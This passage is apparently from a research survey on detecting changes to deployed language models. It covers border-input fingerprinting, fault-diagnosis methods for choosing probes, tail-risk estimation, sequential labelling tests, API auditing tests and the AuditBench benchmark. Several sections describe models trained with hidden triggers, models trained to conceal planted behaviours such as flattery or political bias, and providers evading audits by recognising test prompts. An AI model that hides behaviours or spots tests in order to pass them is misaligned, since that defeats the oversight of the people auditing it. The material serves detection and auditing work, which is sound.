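A border input with two tied tokens also responds to only one direction of weight change. All its information concerns the difference between the two logits, so F approaches a rank-one matrix as the temperature falls, even though its trace is very large. Almost every randomly chosen change has some component along that direction, so a handful of border inputs can detect many different changes. They would miss a change fitted to preserve the ties, or one that acts only through a neuron that no probe activates, like the fishing neuron in the toy refusal model.

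### The B3IT test

Chauvin and colleagues turn this into a procedure that needs only output tokens, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT):

1. Send many very short prompts, usually one token long, three times each at the lowest available temperature.
2. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token.
3. Sample each of these border inputs 50 times to record a reference distribution.
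4. Later, sample five border inputs three times each and compare the results with the reference.

Sampling each prompt only three times in the first step keeps the number of queries low. If a prompt has two equally likely first tokens, three samples will include both 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two samples. A fourth sample would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs.

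The simplest rule for the last step is to report a change if any token appears in one set of samples and not in the other. This rule rarely misses a collapsed tie, but with so few samples it would raise frequent false alarms. When an unchanged model picks between two tokens at random, three draws all give the same token a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, at least one would appear to have lost a token in 76% of checks.

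The experiments instead average the total variation distance between the new samples and the reference over the five prompts. If each of the five ties collapses to a single token, that average is 0.5. An unchanged model with evenly split ties averages 0.25 and reaches 0.5 only about once in 1,000 checks.

Chauvin and colleagues first tested B3IT on controlled changes to nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models for between 1 and 4,096 steps, pruned them, and added random noise to their weights. Out of 20,000 prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 were border inputs. B3IT's AUROC averaged 0.9 across all the changes, and was 0.87 even for models fine-tuned for one step on one example. Five prompts sampled ten times each detected changes better than one prompt sampled 50 times, as one would expect if each border input detects changes in only a narrow range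 of directions.

Hourly checks with this version would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same money, Gao and colleagues' comparison of sampled texts, run at temperature 0, reached an AUROC of 0.61, and reaching 0.88 took $67 a year. The earlier method based on log probabilities did slightly better than B3IT, but many services don't provide log probabilities.

### Border inputs on live services

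Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits on commercial services, even though logits are real numbers and should almost never tie. They attribute the ties to rounding, which can make two close logits equal, and to small fluctuations in the computation.

A search of 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers, found at least one border input on 73% of them with 1,000 prompts. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including models that have to reason before answering raised it to 78%. The search covered only endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the share may differ for the most expensive models. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

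A border input for one model is almost useless for another. A prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had only 1.07 times the odds of other prompts of being one on an endpoint with a different model. For the same model at a different provider, the ratio was 2.40. The serving system also matters. In an earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own service and none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests.

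That earlier search covered 93 endpoints, and Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 of them once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes, a redirect on January 29, 2026 that sent requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the others have no public record to check against, so the monitoring doesn't establish how many changes B3IT missed. It also doesn't establish how many alarms reflected changed weights, because a new compiler or a different processor can break a tie as easily as fine-tuning can.

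### Sensitive probes are easier to recognize

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the more sensitive a set of probes is compared with ordinary inputs, the easier it is to distinguish the probes from those inputs statistically. This makes highly sensitive probes less suitable when a test needs to resemble ordinary use.

For a given range of possible modifications to a model, let s(x) be the probability that a random one changes the model's answer to input x. The excess sensitivity is the average of s over the probes minus its average over ordinary inputs. The theorem is that the total variation distance between the probes and the ordinary inputs is at least the excess sensitivity. This holds because s lies between 0 and 1, and the average of such a quantity can't differ between two populations by more than their total variation distance.

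Hoque and colleagues used 270 modified models to measure the excess sensitivity of five methods of testing image classifiers. The modifications included fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and hidden triggers.

| Method | What it looks for | Excess sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | Inputs near steep boundaries between classes | 0.423 |
| IBSF | Inputs near points where several classes meet | 0.387 |
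| PublicCheck | Images close to the point where the label changes | 0.223 |
| MiSentry | Inputs on which modified copies disagree with the original | 0.137 |
| SSF | Inputs with a large gradient in the last layer's weights | 0.059 |

The three methods that look for boundaries between classes, the image counterpart of ties between tokens, have the highest excess sensitivity. SSF, which resembles the 2018 method, has the lowest, probably because this test counted only changed labels, and a large gradient moves a classifier's probabilities without necessarily bringing the image close to a boundary. The figures, and possibly the order, depend on the mixture of modifications tested.

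The proof doesn't depend on the inputs being images, so its limit also applies to inconspicuous prompts. If a tester's prompts are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of ordinary traffic, a random modification will change the model's answers to them at most 5 percentage points more often than its answers to ordinary prompts.

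## Which probes best reveal a specific harmful change?

A model's outputs on border inputs and sensitive samples can shift after many kinds of change, harmful or not. An evaluator is often worried about a specific change, such as a model that has stopped refusing to help people make toxins. The evaluator can then describe one or more hypothetical altered models. A good probe is one that the baseline and the altered models respond to differently, even if it is insensitive to every other change.

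### Active fault diagnosis

Control engineers have studied this problem since the late 1980s as active fault diagnosis. *Input design for active fault diagnosis* (Heirung and Mesbah, 2019) contrasts it with passive diagnosis, in which engineers only watch a system's ordinary inputs and outputs. Its example is a car moving at constant speed on a straight road, where nothing shows whether the brakes work until the driver taps the pedal. Automatic controllers make passive diagnosis even harder because they hide the effects of faults by compensating for them.

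The engineer starts with a model of the healthy system and a model of each fault, then designs an auxiliary signal, an input that makes these models predict different outputs. *The Design of Auxiliary Signals for Robust Active Failure Detection* gives the condition for two models. Let A₀(v) be the set of outputs that the healthy system could produce in response to the signal v, allowing for noise and an unknown starting state, and let A₁(v) be the same set for the faulty system. The signal guarantees a correct diagnosis if and only if

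A₀(v) ∩ A₁(v) = ∅,

which means that no output is consistent with both models. Engineers call such a signal proper. If a proper signal exists, it is usually easy to find one, because an unreasonably large signal will often do. But a large signal can exceed what the equipment tolerates or disrupt its normal work, so the design problem is to

minimize ‖v‖² subject to A₀(v) ∩ A₁(v) = ∅,

where ‖v‖² is the signal's energy.

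Suppose a healthy motor responds to an input signal v with output v + e, and a faulty one with 0.5v + e, where the noise e is always smaller than 1 in size. At v = 2, the healthy output lies between 1 and 3 and the faulty one between 0 and 2, so a reading of 1.5 could come from either motor. At v = 4, the ranges are 3 to 5 and 1 to 3, and this is the smallest signal at which they don't overlap.

In a simulated example from *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024), an engineer could not reliably tell which of several models was correct just by watching a system under normal control. After adding a small, energy-limited input, the engineer could identify the correct model after 400 time steps. *Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025) applies the same idea of separation to relays in power grids.

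If the noise has no upper limit, as with Gaussian noise, the two sets always overlap and no signal can guarantee a correct diagnosis, so the engineer tries to make a wrong one unlikely. In the Bayesian version that Heirung and Mesbah describe, each model has a prior probability, and after the test the engineer picks the model with the highest posterior probability. The probability of error is the probability that this rule picks the wrong model. For the motor, with noise of variance 1 and equal prior probabilities, it is 16% at v = 4 and 2.3% at v = 8.

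That probability is hard to compute when there are many outputs, so engineers often minimize an upper bound on it. One bound uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. For the motor at v = 8, the bound is 6.8%, three times the true value, but it is still useful for the design because it falls as the predictions separate.

Sampled text from a language model always requires the probabilistic version, because softmax gives every token a positive probability, which makes any response possible under both models. But if the ordinary fluctuations in log probabilities never exceed 0.1, a single query can separate two models whose log probabilities differ by more than 0.2.

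The constraints on a test also differ. A prompt doesn't disturb a model with fixed weights, so signal energy has no direct counterpart. Instead, an evaluator has to limit the number of queries and human judgments, and the chance that the model will recognize the test.

### When more data cannot settle the question

Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, define a number λ that measures how well a sequence of inputs distinguishes the true fault from its rivals. For each rival model, they take the difference between its predicted measurements and the true model's, measure it relative to the prediction's uncertainty, square it, and average it over a window of time. λ is the smallest such average over all rivals and windows. If λ is zero, at least one wrong model makes the same predictions as the true one, and more data from the same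 inputs won't distinguish them.

One example is an object that an engineer can push in two directions. In the faulty version, pushes in the second direction have half their normal effect. An engineer who pushes only in the first direction cannot distinguish the faulty version from the normal one, no matter how hard or long they push.

A positive λ is necessary but not sufficient for the belief in the true fault to approach certainty. The theorem of Kong and colleagues also requires that λ grow without limit as the window lengthens and that the state estimates remain stable.

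Independent queries to a language model are simpler, because evidence accumulates at a steady average rate. If the model has changed, each response to a question raises the log-odds of the altered model over the baseline by, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' response distributions for that question. In the toy refusal model, the change (−3, +3) leaves the English toxin question at 95% refusals, so the divergence is zero and no number of responses to that question can reveal the change. On the French question, refusals fall to 50% and the divergence is 0.86. A tester who starts at even odds therefore needs about six responses to reach 99% confidence, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6.

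In *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017), Khandelwal, Weiland and Khalate choose the input that maximizes the smallest mismatch between the system's output and any wrong model. For linear systems, each mismatch is ζᵀQζ, where Q is an observability Gramian and ζ is the state the input drives the system into. Without modeling errors, diagnosis is impossible exactly when even the best input leaves some mismatch at zero. An evaluator of a language model can compute this maximum only over a list of candidate prompts, so a zero may just mean that the list is too narrow.

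### T-optimal design

Statisticians have a similar criterion for choosing between rival regression models. Atkinson and Fedorov introduced it in 1975 under the name T-optimality. As *T-optimal designs for multi-factor polynomial regression models via a semidefinite relaxation method* (2018) explains, one model is fixed and the other may take any plausible parameters. The design maximizes the error that remains after the second model has been fitted as closely as possible to the first:

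max over ξ of min over θ₂ of Σ ξ(x) [η₁(x) − η₂(x, θ₂)]².

Here ξ(x) is the share of measurements taken at x, η₁ is the first model's prediction, and η₂ is the second's with parameters θ₂.

Suppose the first model is the curve x² and the second is any straight line, with x between −1 and 1. Measurements at −1 and 1 alone can't distinguish the models, because a line can match the curve exactly at both points. The T-optimal design puts a quarter of the measurements at −1, half at 0 and a quarter at 1. The best-fitting line is then flat at ½, with an average squared error of 0.25. Splitting the measurements equally among the three points gives an error of only 0.22.

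The inner minimum matters for language models because a feared change can take many forms. In the toy model, suppose the harmful change lowers w₁ by 3 and may also shift w₂ by any amount s. The log-odds then change by −3 + s on the English toxin question and by −3 on the French one. If the evaluator builds a single example with s = 0, the two questions appear to reveal the change equally well. But when s = 3, the English log-odds do not change, so the T-optimal design assigns every query to the French question.

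*Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) points out that the best design is sensitive to the parameters assumed for the fixed model, which is an important weakness. Atkinson and Fedorov had already proposed averaging over possible parameter values or designing for the worst one. Other extensions compare more than two models. *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) constructs designs without singling out any model in advance.

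### Building probes from altered copies

An evaluator who has the baseline weights can adapt these methods to a language model:

1. Make several altered copies of the baseline that have the feared change, using different training data, methods and random seeds. Also make copies with harmless updates.
2. Run a large pool of candidate prompts through every copy, and measure how far each copy's output distribution diverges from the baseline's.
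3. Choose a small set of prompts that together separate every harmful copy from the baseline, preferring those on which the harmless copies barely move.
4. Test the chosen set on harmful and harmless copies that played no part in choosing it.

The choice in the third step depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. In *Input Design for Model Discrimination and Fault Detection via Convex Relaxation*, Cheong and Manchester (2013) consider two rules: a worst-case rule that maximizes the smallest separation, and a weighted average that can favor the more likely models. Suppose three harmful copies diverge from the baseline as follows, in nats per response.

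| Prompt | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the evaluator can keep two prompts, choosing them by unweighted average gives prompts 1 and 2. Their combined divergence for copy C is only 0.01, so detecting that copy with 80% power would take about 310 runs of the pair. Choosing by the worst-case rule gives prompts 2 and 3, which would detect C in about 15 runs and still separate A and B easily.

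The same paper distinguishes two design problems: finding the input that uses the fewest resources to achieve a required reliability, and finding the most reliable input within a fixed resource limit. It also gives a guarantee that if the input separates every pair of models by a stated margin, a follow-up test will reject all the wrong models and keep the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Ten harmful copies and a baseline make 55 pairs, but an evaluator who only wants to know whether the baseline is still in place needs to separate only the ten pairs that include it.

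Complete altered models can show the effects of large changes, while the harm Gramian covers only small ones. In the toy model with a fishing neuron, a small change to the inactive neuron's weights has no effect, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a question about fishing would be useful. But an altered copy in which the neuron works has a divergence of 2.7 on a toxin question that mentions fishing. The evaluator still has to include such a question in the pool to find this difference.

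### When the real change differs from the examples

Diagnosis from a fixed list of models will select one of them even when all are wrong. Kong and colleagues warn that the standard Bayesian update may then assign a high probability to the wrong fault. Before each update, they therefore use a chi-square test of each model's prediction errors to check whether it fits the measurements, and exclude the models that fail. This lets them report that the true fault matches none of the listed models. With a 5% threshold, the test will also sometimes reject the correct model by chance.

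For a language model, this safeguard works when the real change produces responses that neither the baseline nor the altered copies would give, but it doesn't help if the change leaves the baseline's behavior intact on every chosen probe. Kong and colleagues explicitly assume that an unmodeled fault can be distinguished using the chosen inputs, which an evaluator cannot take for granted.

In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on flawed code misbehaved when a prompt asked for a Python string, and GPT-4o trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved when a prompt mentioned a fishing trip. An evaluator who built probes only from the first model would probably choose prompts that resemble code, and could then miss the second model's misbehavior.

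A better check in the fourth step is to hold out an entire kind of training data or trigger, since randomly chosen copies wouldn't expose this weakness if they came from the same training recipe as the rest. Outside collections of models with planted behaviors, such as AuditBench, can serve the same purpose. Even then, a good result is evidence only that the probes can detect changes broadly like the held-out ones. Someone who knows the probes can also train a model to answer them as the baseline would.

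### Estimating rare harmful outputs

An evaluator may use the right prompt and still miss a harmful response because the model rarely produces one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. It first collected one response per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 responses to each request. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

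| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Taking 10,000 samples per prompt is expensive, so they turned to importance sampling. They draw k responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and estimate the original's probability of harm as

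(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes response xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version writes it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if another model judges the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original produces harm once in 10,000 responses and the unsafe version once in ten, and p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the same for every harmful response. Each harmful response then counts as 0.001. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the original's actual rate, with a standard error of about 13% of that rate. Sampling from the original model would take more than half a million responses to reach the same accuracy.

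Real savings are smaller because the ratio varies between responses, and a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the estimate. The unsafe version should therefore resemble the original as closely as possible while still producing harm. Angell and colleagues create it by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. The vector is the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They can also mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the steering strength, mixture and switching point in a trial on 10% of the requests.

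The resulting estimates required 10 to 20 times fewer responses and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful response on average and none about 37% of the time, so the comparison is noisy. It also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harm. Smaller estimates, some as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², have not been checked directly against ordinary sampling.

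Small changes in wording had large effects. When another model rewrote a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 0.19. Comparing two versions of a model on one wording may therefore reveal little about how they respond to the same request worded differently. Testing several wordings is more informative. Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the worst-case risk among the remaining 70%.

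An evaluator could look for a harmful weight change by estimating these probabilities before and after an update. A rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ would be serious even if both versions refused in every ordinary test. But the method requires access to the weights, and the judge can make mistakes. It also needs an unsafe version that produces the same kinds of harm as the updated model. If the update introduces a new kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces, the estimate will still be correct on average, but a small sample will usually give one that is too low.

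### Betting against the null hypothesis

Some judgments require human labels, which are often the main cost of a test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by no more than a set tolerance. SOLD chooses which prompts people should label and stops when the evidence is sufficient.

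An evaluator who reruns an ordinary significance test after every label and stops at the first positive result will get too many false alarms, because each test is another chance of one. SOLD instead uses tests based on betting. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets against the null hypothesis, on terms that give no expected profit if that hypothesis is true and never let the wealth fall below zero. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every label, stop at any time, and reject the null hypothesis if the wealth has reached 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

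In a simplified case, the evaluator uses only questions that exactly one version answers correctly, and the null hypothesis is that the new version wins at most half of them. The evaluator bets half the current wealth on the new version each time, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the new version wins 80% of these questions, the natural logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.186 per label, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 16 labels.

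SOLD runs four such tests to cover its three possible decisions. Two of the null hypotheses can be true at once, so it requires a wealth of 40 to keep the overall probability of a wrong decision at most 5%.

### Choosing what people should label

A language model acts as a judge by predicting, for every prompt, whether only the new version is right (+1), only the old one is right (−1), or neither applies (0). SOLD uses human labels to correct these predictions. When a person labels prompt x, the resulting estimate of the change in accuracy is

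average prediction + (label − prediction for x) / r(x),

where r(x) is how often the design chooses x relative to uniform sampling. Dividing by r(x) gives more weight to prompts that the design rarely chooses.

The usual choice, Neyman allocation, minimizes the variance of the estimate by labeling each prompt with probability r(x) proportional to the judge's uncertainty, so it rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right, so its prediction is close to +1. If r(x) is 0.1, a label of −1 would lower the estimate by nearly 20. The evaluator has to keep every bet small enough that such a label would not wipe out the wealth, which limits bets to about a tenth of what would be safe with r(x) = 1. The wealth therefore grows slowly even if no such label ever occurs.

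SOLD gives each prompt a chance of being labeled that is at least proportional to how far its label could fall below the judge's prediction. It puts the remaining labeling effort where it most speeds up the growth of wealth. Zhou and colleagues prove that as the permitted error rate approaches zero, no procedure that bets on these corrected estimates needs fewer draws on average.

Their simulations show that minimizing variance can require more labels when the judge is more accurate. In the hardest case, where the true improvement was 7 percentage points and the tolerance was 5, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. SOLD needed 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84.1% accurate, but only 518 with the most accurate one.

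They also replayed four model updates on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The answers were already known, but each method received an answer only when it "labeled" that question. The table shows each method's average number of labels relative to SOLD, over eight combinations of update and tolerance.

| Method | Labels relative to SOLD |
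|---|---|
| SOLD | 1.00 |
| Random prompts, with the judge | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half random | 1.82 |
| Random prompts, without the judge | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 9.47 |

No method made a wrong decision in any of the 9,600 runs. Most of the reduction in labels compared with random labeling came from using the judge, and SOLD's choice of prompts added a smaller gain. Adjusting the judge's probabilities as labels arrived reduced the number of labels SOLD needed by another 14%. A poor judge makes SOLD slower but doesn't weaken the limit on wrong decisions.

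### From accuracy to harm

SOLD as published would not detect a model that had become dangerous without becoming less accurate. To detect one, an evaluator would have to redefine the outcome, for example as +1 if only the new version's response is harmful, −1 if only the old version's is, and 0 otherwise. Labelers would need a written standard of harm, and the judge would have to predict harm instead of correctness.

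The tolerance would also have to be much smaller. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, SOLD would correctly classify an update that made 1% of responses harmful as negligible. And because SOLD tests an average over prompts, improvements on some prompts could cancel out new harm on others. The evaluator could count only newly harmful responses, but random sampling would produce some even if the weights hadn't changed, so the tolerance would have to allow for them.

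Zhou and colleagues also treat each prompt's outcome as fixed once the responses exist. That suits multiple-choice answers better than a harm that appears in one response out of 1,000, which a single response per prompt would usually miss. Finally, when both versions choose the same multiple-choice answer, SOLD can record a zero without a human label. Free-text responses are rarely identical, so almost any prompt might need one. In the simulations, this raised the number of labels SOLD needed per decision from 23–159 to 128–1,535.

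## How well do current tests detect changes in deployed language models?

A customer can check for less than a dollar whether an online service is running the open model it advertises. This check shows only whether the outputs differ from what the advertised model would write. Detecting whether a model has learned a harmful behavior is a separate task, and researchers usually measure success at it on models into which they have deliberately introduced the behavior.

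### Maximum mean discrepancy

Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares a service's responses with reference responses from the published weights or from the same service at an earlier date. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This depends on a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two responses to the same prompt are:

MMD = (average k between two reference responses) + (average k between two service responses) − 2 × (average k between one of each).

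If both sources produce responses with the same probabilities, responses resemble each other as much across the two groups as within them, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Suppose the answers are one word long, and the reference answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while the service answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.52, two service answers match with probability 0.82, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

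With this kernel, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. The test therefore ignores how tokens combine. If one model writes "yes, sir" and "no, madam" equally often and another writes "yes, madam" and "no, sir" equally often, the MMD is zero. A kernel that checks whether two responses are identical would distinguish these models, but long responses rarely repeat exactly, so a small sample may contain no matches.

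The median power of 77.4% covers quantized and watermarked versions of five open models, tested with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognize its own text. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could detect one model being swapped for another. They detected every swap outside the Llama family, but detected a swap between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B only 76% of the time.

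In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine providers served four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, so an endpoint failed only if its responses differed from those of both versions in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed. The test detected more of them with coding and chat prompts than with Wikipedia passages. Endpoints whose responses were further from the reference model's also tended to differ more from it in coding accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39).

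### Light rounding and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues had much less success with the same statistic. On 8-bit versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 5%. The 77.4% figure is higher partly because it includes watermarking and 4-bit weights, which are easier to detect. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues found that the test also detected 8-bit versions well.

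Other text-only methods also failed to detect quantization. Classifiers trained on 10,000 responses from each version correctly distinguished quantized models from the originals about half the time, no better than guessing. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models named their family and developer but gave their size or numeric precision correctly less than 5% of the time. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

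A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In the experiments on larger models, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5% when 20% of the responses came from the quantized version. The power drops because the MMD adds up squared differences in token frequency. If a fraction ρ of responses comes from the altered model, each difference is multiplied by ρ and the MMD by ρ², so at 20% substitution the MMD is only 4% of its full value.

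A more determined provider could recognize benchmark questions or repeated prompts and answer only those with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, and it defeats any test whose prompts the provider can identify.

### Ranking each response

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder to recognize. It sends prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and uses each one only once.

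For every prompt, the tester also generates 100 responses with the genuine model on a local machine. At each position in a response, the genuine model ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The tester then finds the percentile of the service's score among the 100 local scores. If the service is running the genuine model, every percentile is equally likely. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles from 100 prompts depart from an even spread.

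Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the MMD test, using 100 requests for each. They varied the share of responses from the altered model between 0 and 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that couldn't detect the altered model would still average about 0.05 because of false alarms.

| What the service runs | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
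| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The 8-bit results support Cai and colleagues. Rounding to 8 bits changes nearly every weight, yet neither test reliably detected it. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The rank test detected it within the first pass through 500 training examples, whether harmless or harmful.

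### Counting improbable responses

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, concentrate on partial substitution. Their test looks for individual responses that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The tester runs that model locally on each response from the service and computes

z(T) = Σ(sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √(Σσᵢ²), summed over the tokens.

Here sᵢ is the surprisal of token i, the negative logarithm of its probability at temperature T, and Hᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal of a token the model samples at that position. A response with z = 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's typical writing.

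The tester doesn't know the service's actual temperature, so they try values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keep the one at which the batch's z scores add up to nearly zero. Then they count the responses that still score above 3. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, and fitting the temperature removes most of that shift, but a response from a different model remains an outlier. The expected number of these outliers is proportional to ρ rather than ρ², which helps when substitution is rare.

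With 200 requests and 10% of responses substituted, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type, and the median was 99%. The hardest substitution to detect was between the two most closely related models, with Qwen3.6-27B replacing its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. When Qwen3.6-27B's responses were long and came from its developer's own platform, power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the responses substituted.

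| Test | Responses from the service | Work for the tester | Usable if the weights are secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | 250 | Collect 250 reference responses | Yes, against earlier responses |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 | Generate 10,000 local responses | No |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | 2–8 minutes of scoring on one GPU, after calibration | No |

Access to the weights is a bigger obstacle than fees. The most expensive MMD audit cost $0.93, and API-TAIL's charges ranged from less than $0.01 to $0.16. But two of the three tests need the genuine weights, so only the developer can use them on a closed model such as Claude. Customers of a closed service can still use MMD or B3IT, the test based on near-ties between tokens, to compare its responses over time.

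### AuditBench

None of these tests describes what has changed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an automated investigator can identify a specific hidden behavior. They trained 14 behaviors into the open model Llama 3.3 70B, one per copy. For example, one copy flatters every user, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

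They installed each behavior in two ways. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behavior in a fictional model called PRISM-4. All the copies then played the part of PRISM-4.

Many of these models revealed the behavior when asked, so further training taught them to conceal it. The milder version trained them only on example replies that did not reveal the behavior, while the stronger one also penalized replies that did. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of installing them and two kinds of secrecy training gives 56 models.

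The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed up to ten suspected behaviors. A run succeeded if another model judged that any behavior on the list matched the real one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
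|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Auxiliary model writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Auxiliary model sets up conversations and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Auxiliary model writes plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The tool helped only when an auxiliary model wrote the text for the target to continue. When the agent had to write that text itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs, and overall it did no better than with chat alone. The Petri reports distracted the agent. Agents that read them questioned the target roughly a third as often, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior.

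Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Having a model continue plain text exposed 86.6% of the behaviors installed through documents when the secrecy training was mild, and 82.6% when it was strong. Some of this success probably comes from recovering the training data rather than provoking the behavior, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior may write more of them. For models that learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary chat.

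Real training seldom includes documents that describe the model's flaws, so the models trained on conversations are probably a better guide to unexpected changes. However, Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, and they warn that behaviors installed by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually.

The 58% is not comparable to the power of a statistical test. The agent is told that researchers have planted a specific behavior and that it should keep searching, whereas an auditor of a real update doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The benchmark also gives no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models contain a planted behavior. An agent that always lists ten suspicions would list ten for an unchanged model too.

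One discovery was closer to real auditing because nobody had planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for other odd behavior, and found that many targets kept writing after their reply and invented the user's next message. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger secrecy training, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

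### Does a difference in outputs mean the weights have changed?

The strength of a test's signal is a poor guide to whether a model's weights have changed, partly because a provider can change a service's outputs without changing the weights. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the strongest signals came from unchanged models with hidden jailbreak prompts added. Some 8-bit versions gave no signal, even though nearly all their weights differed from the originals.

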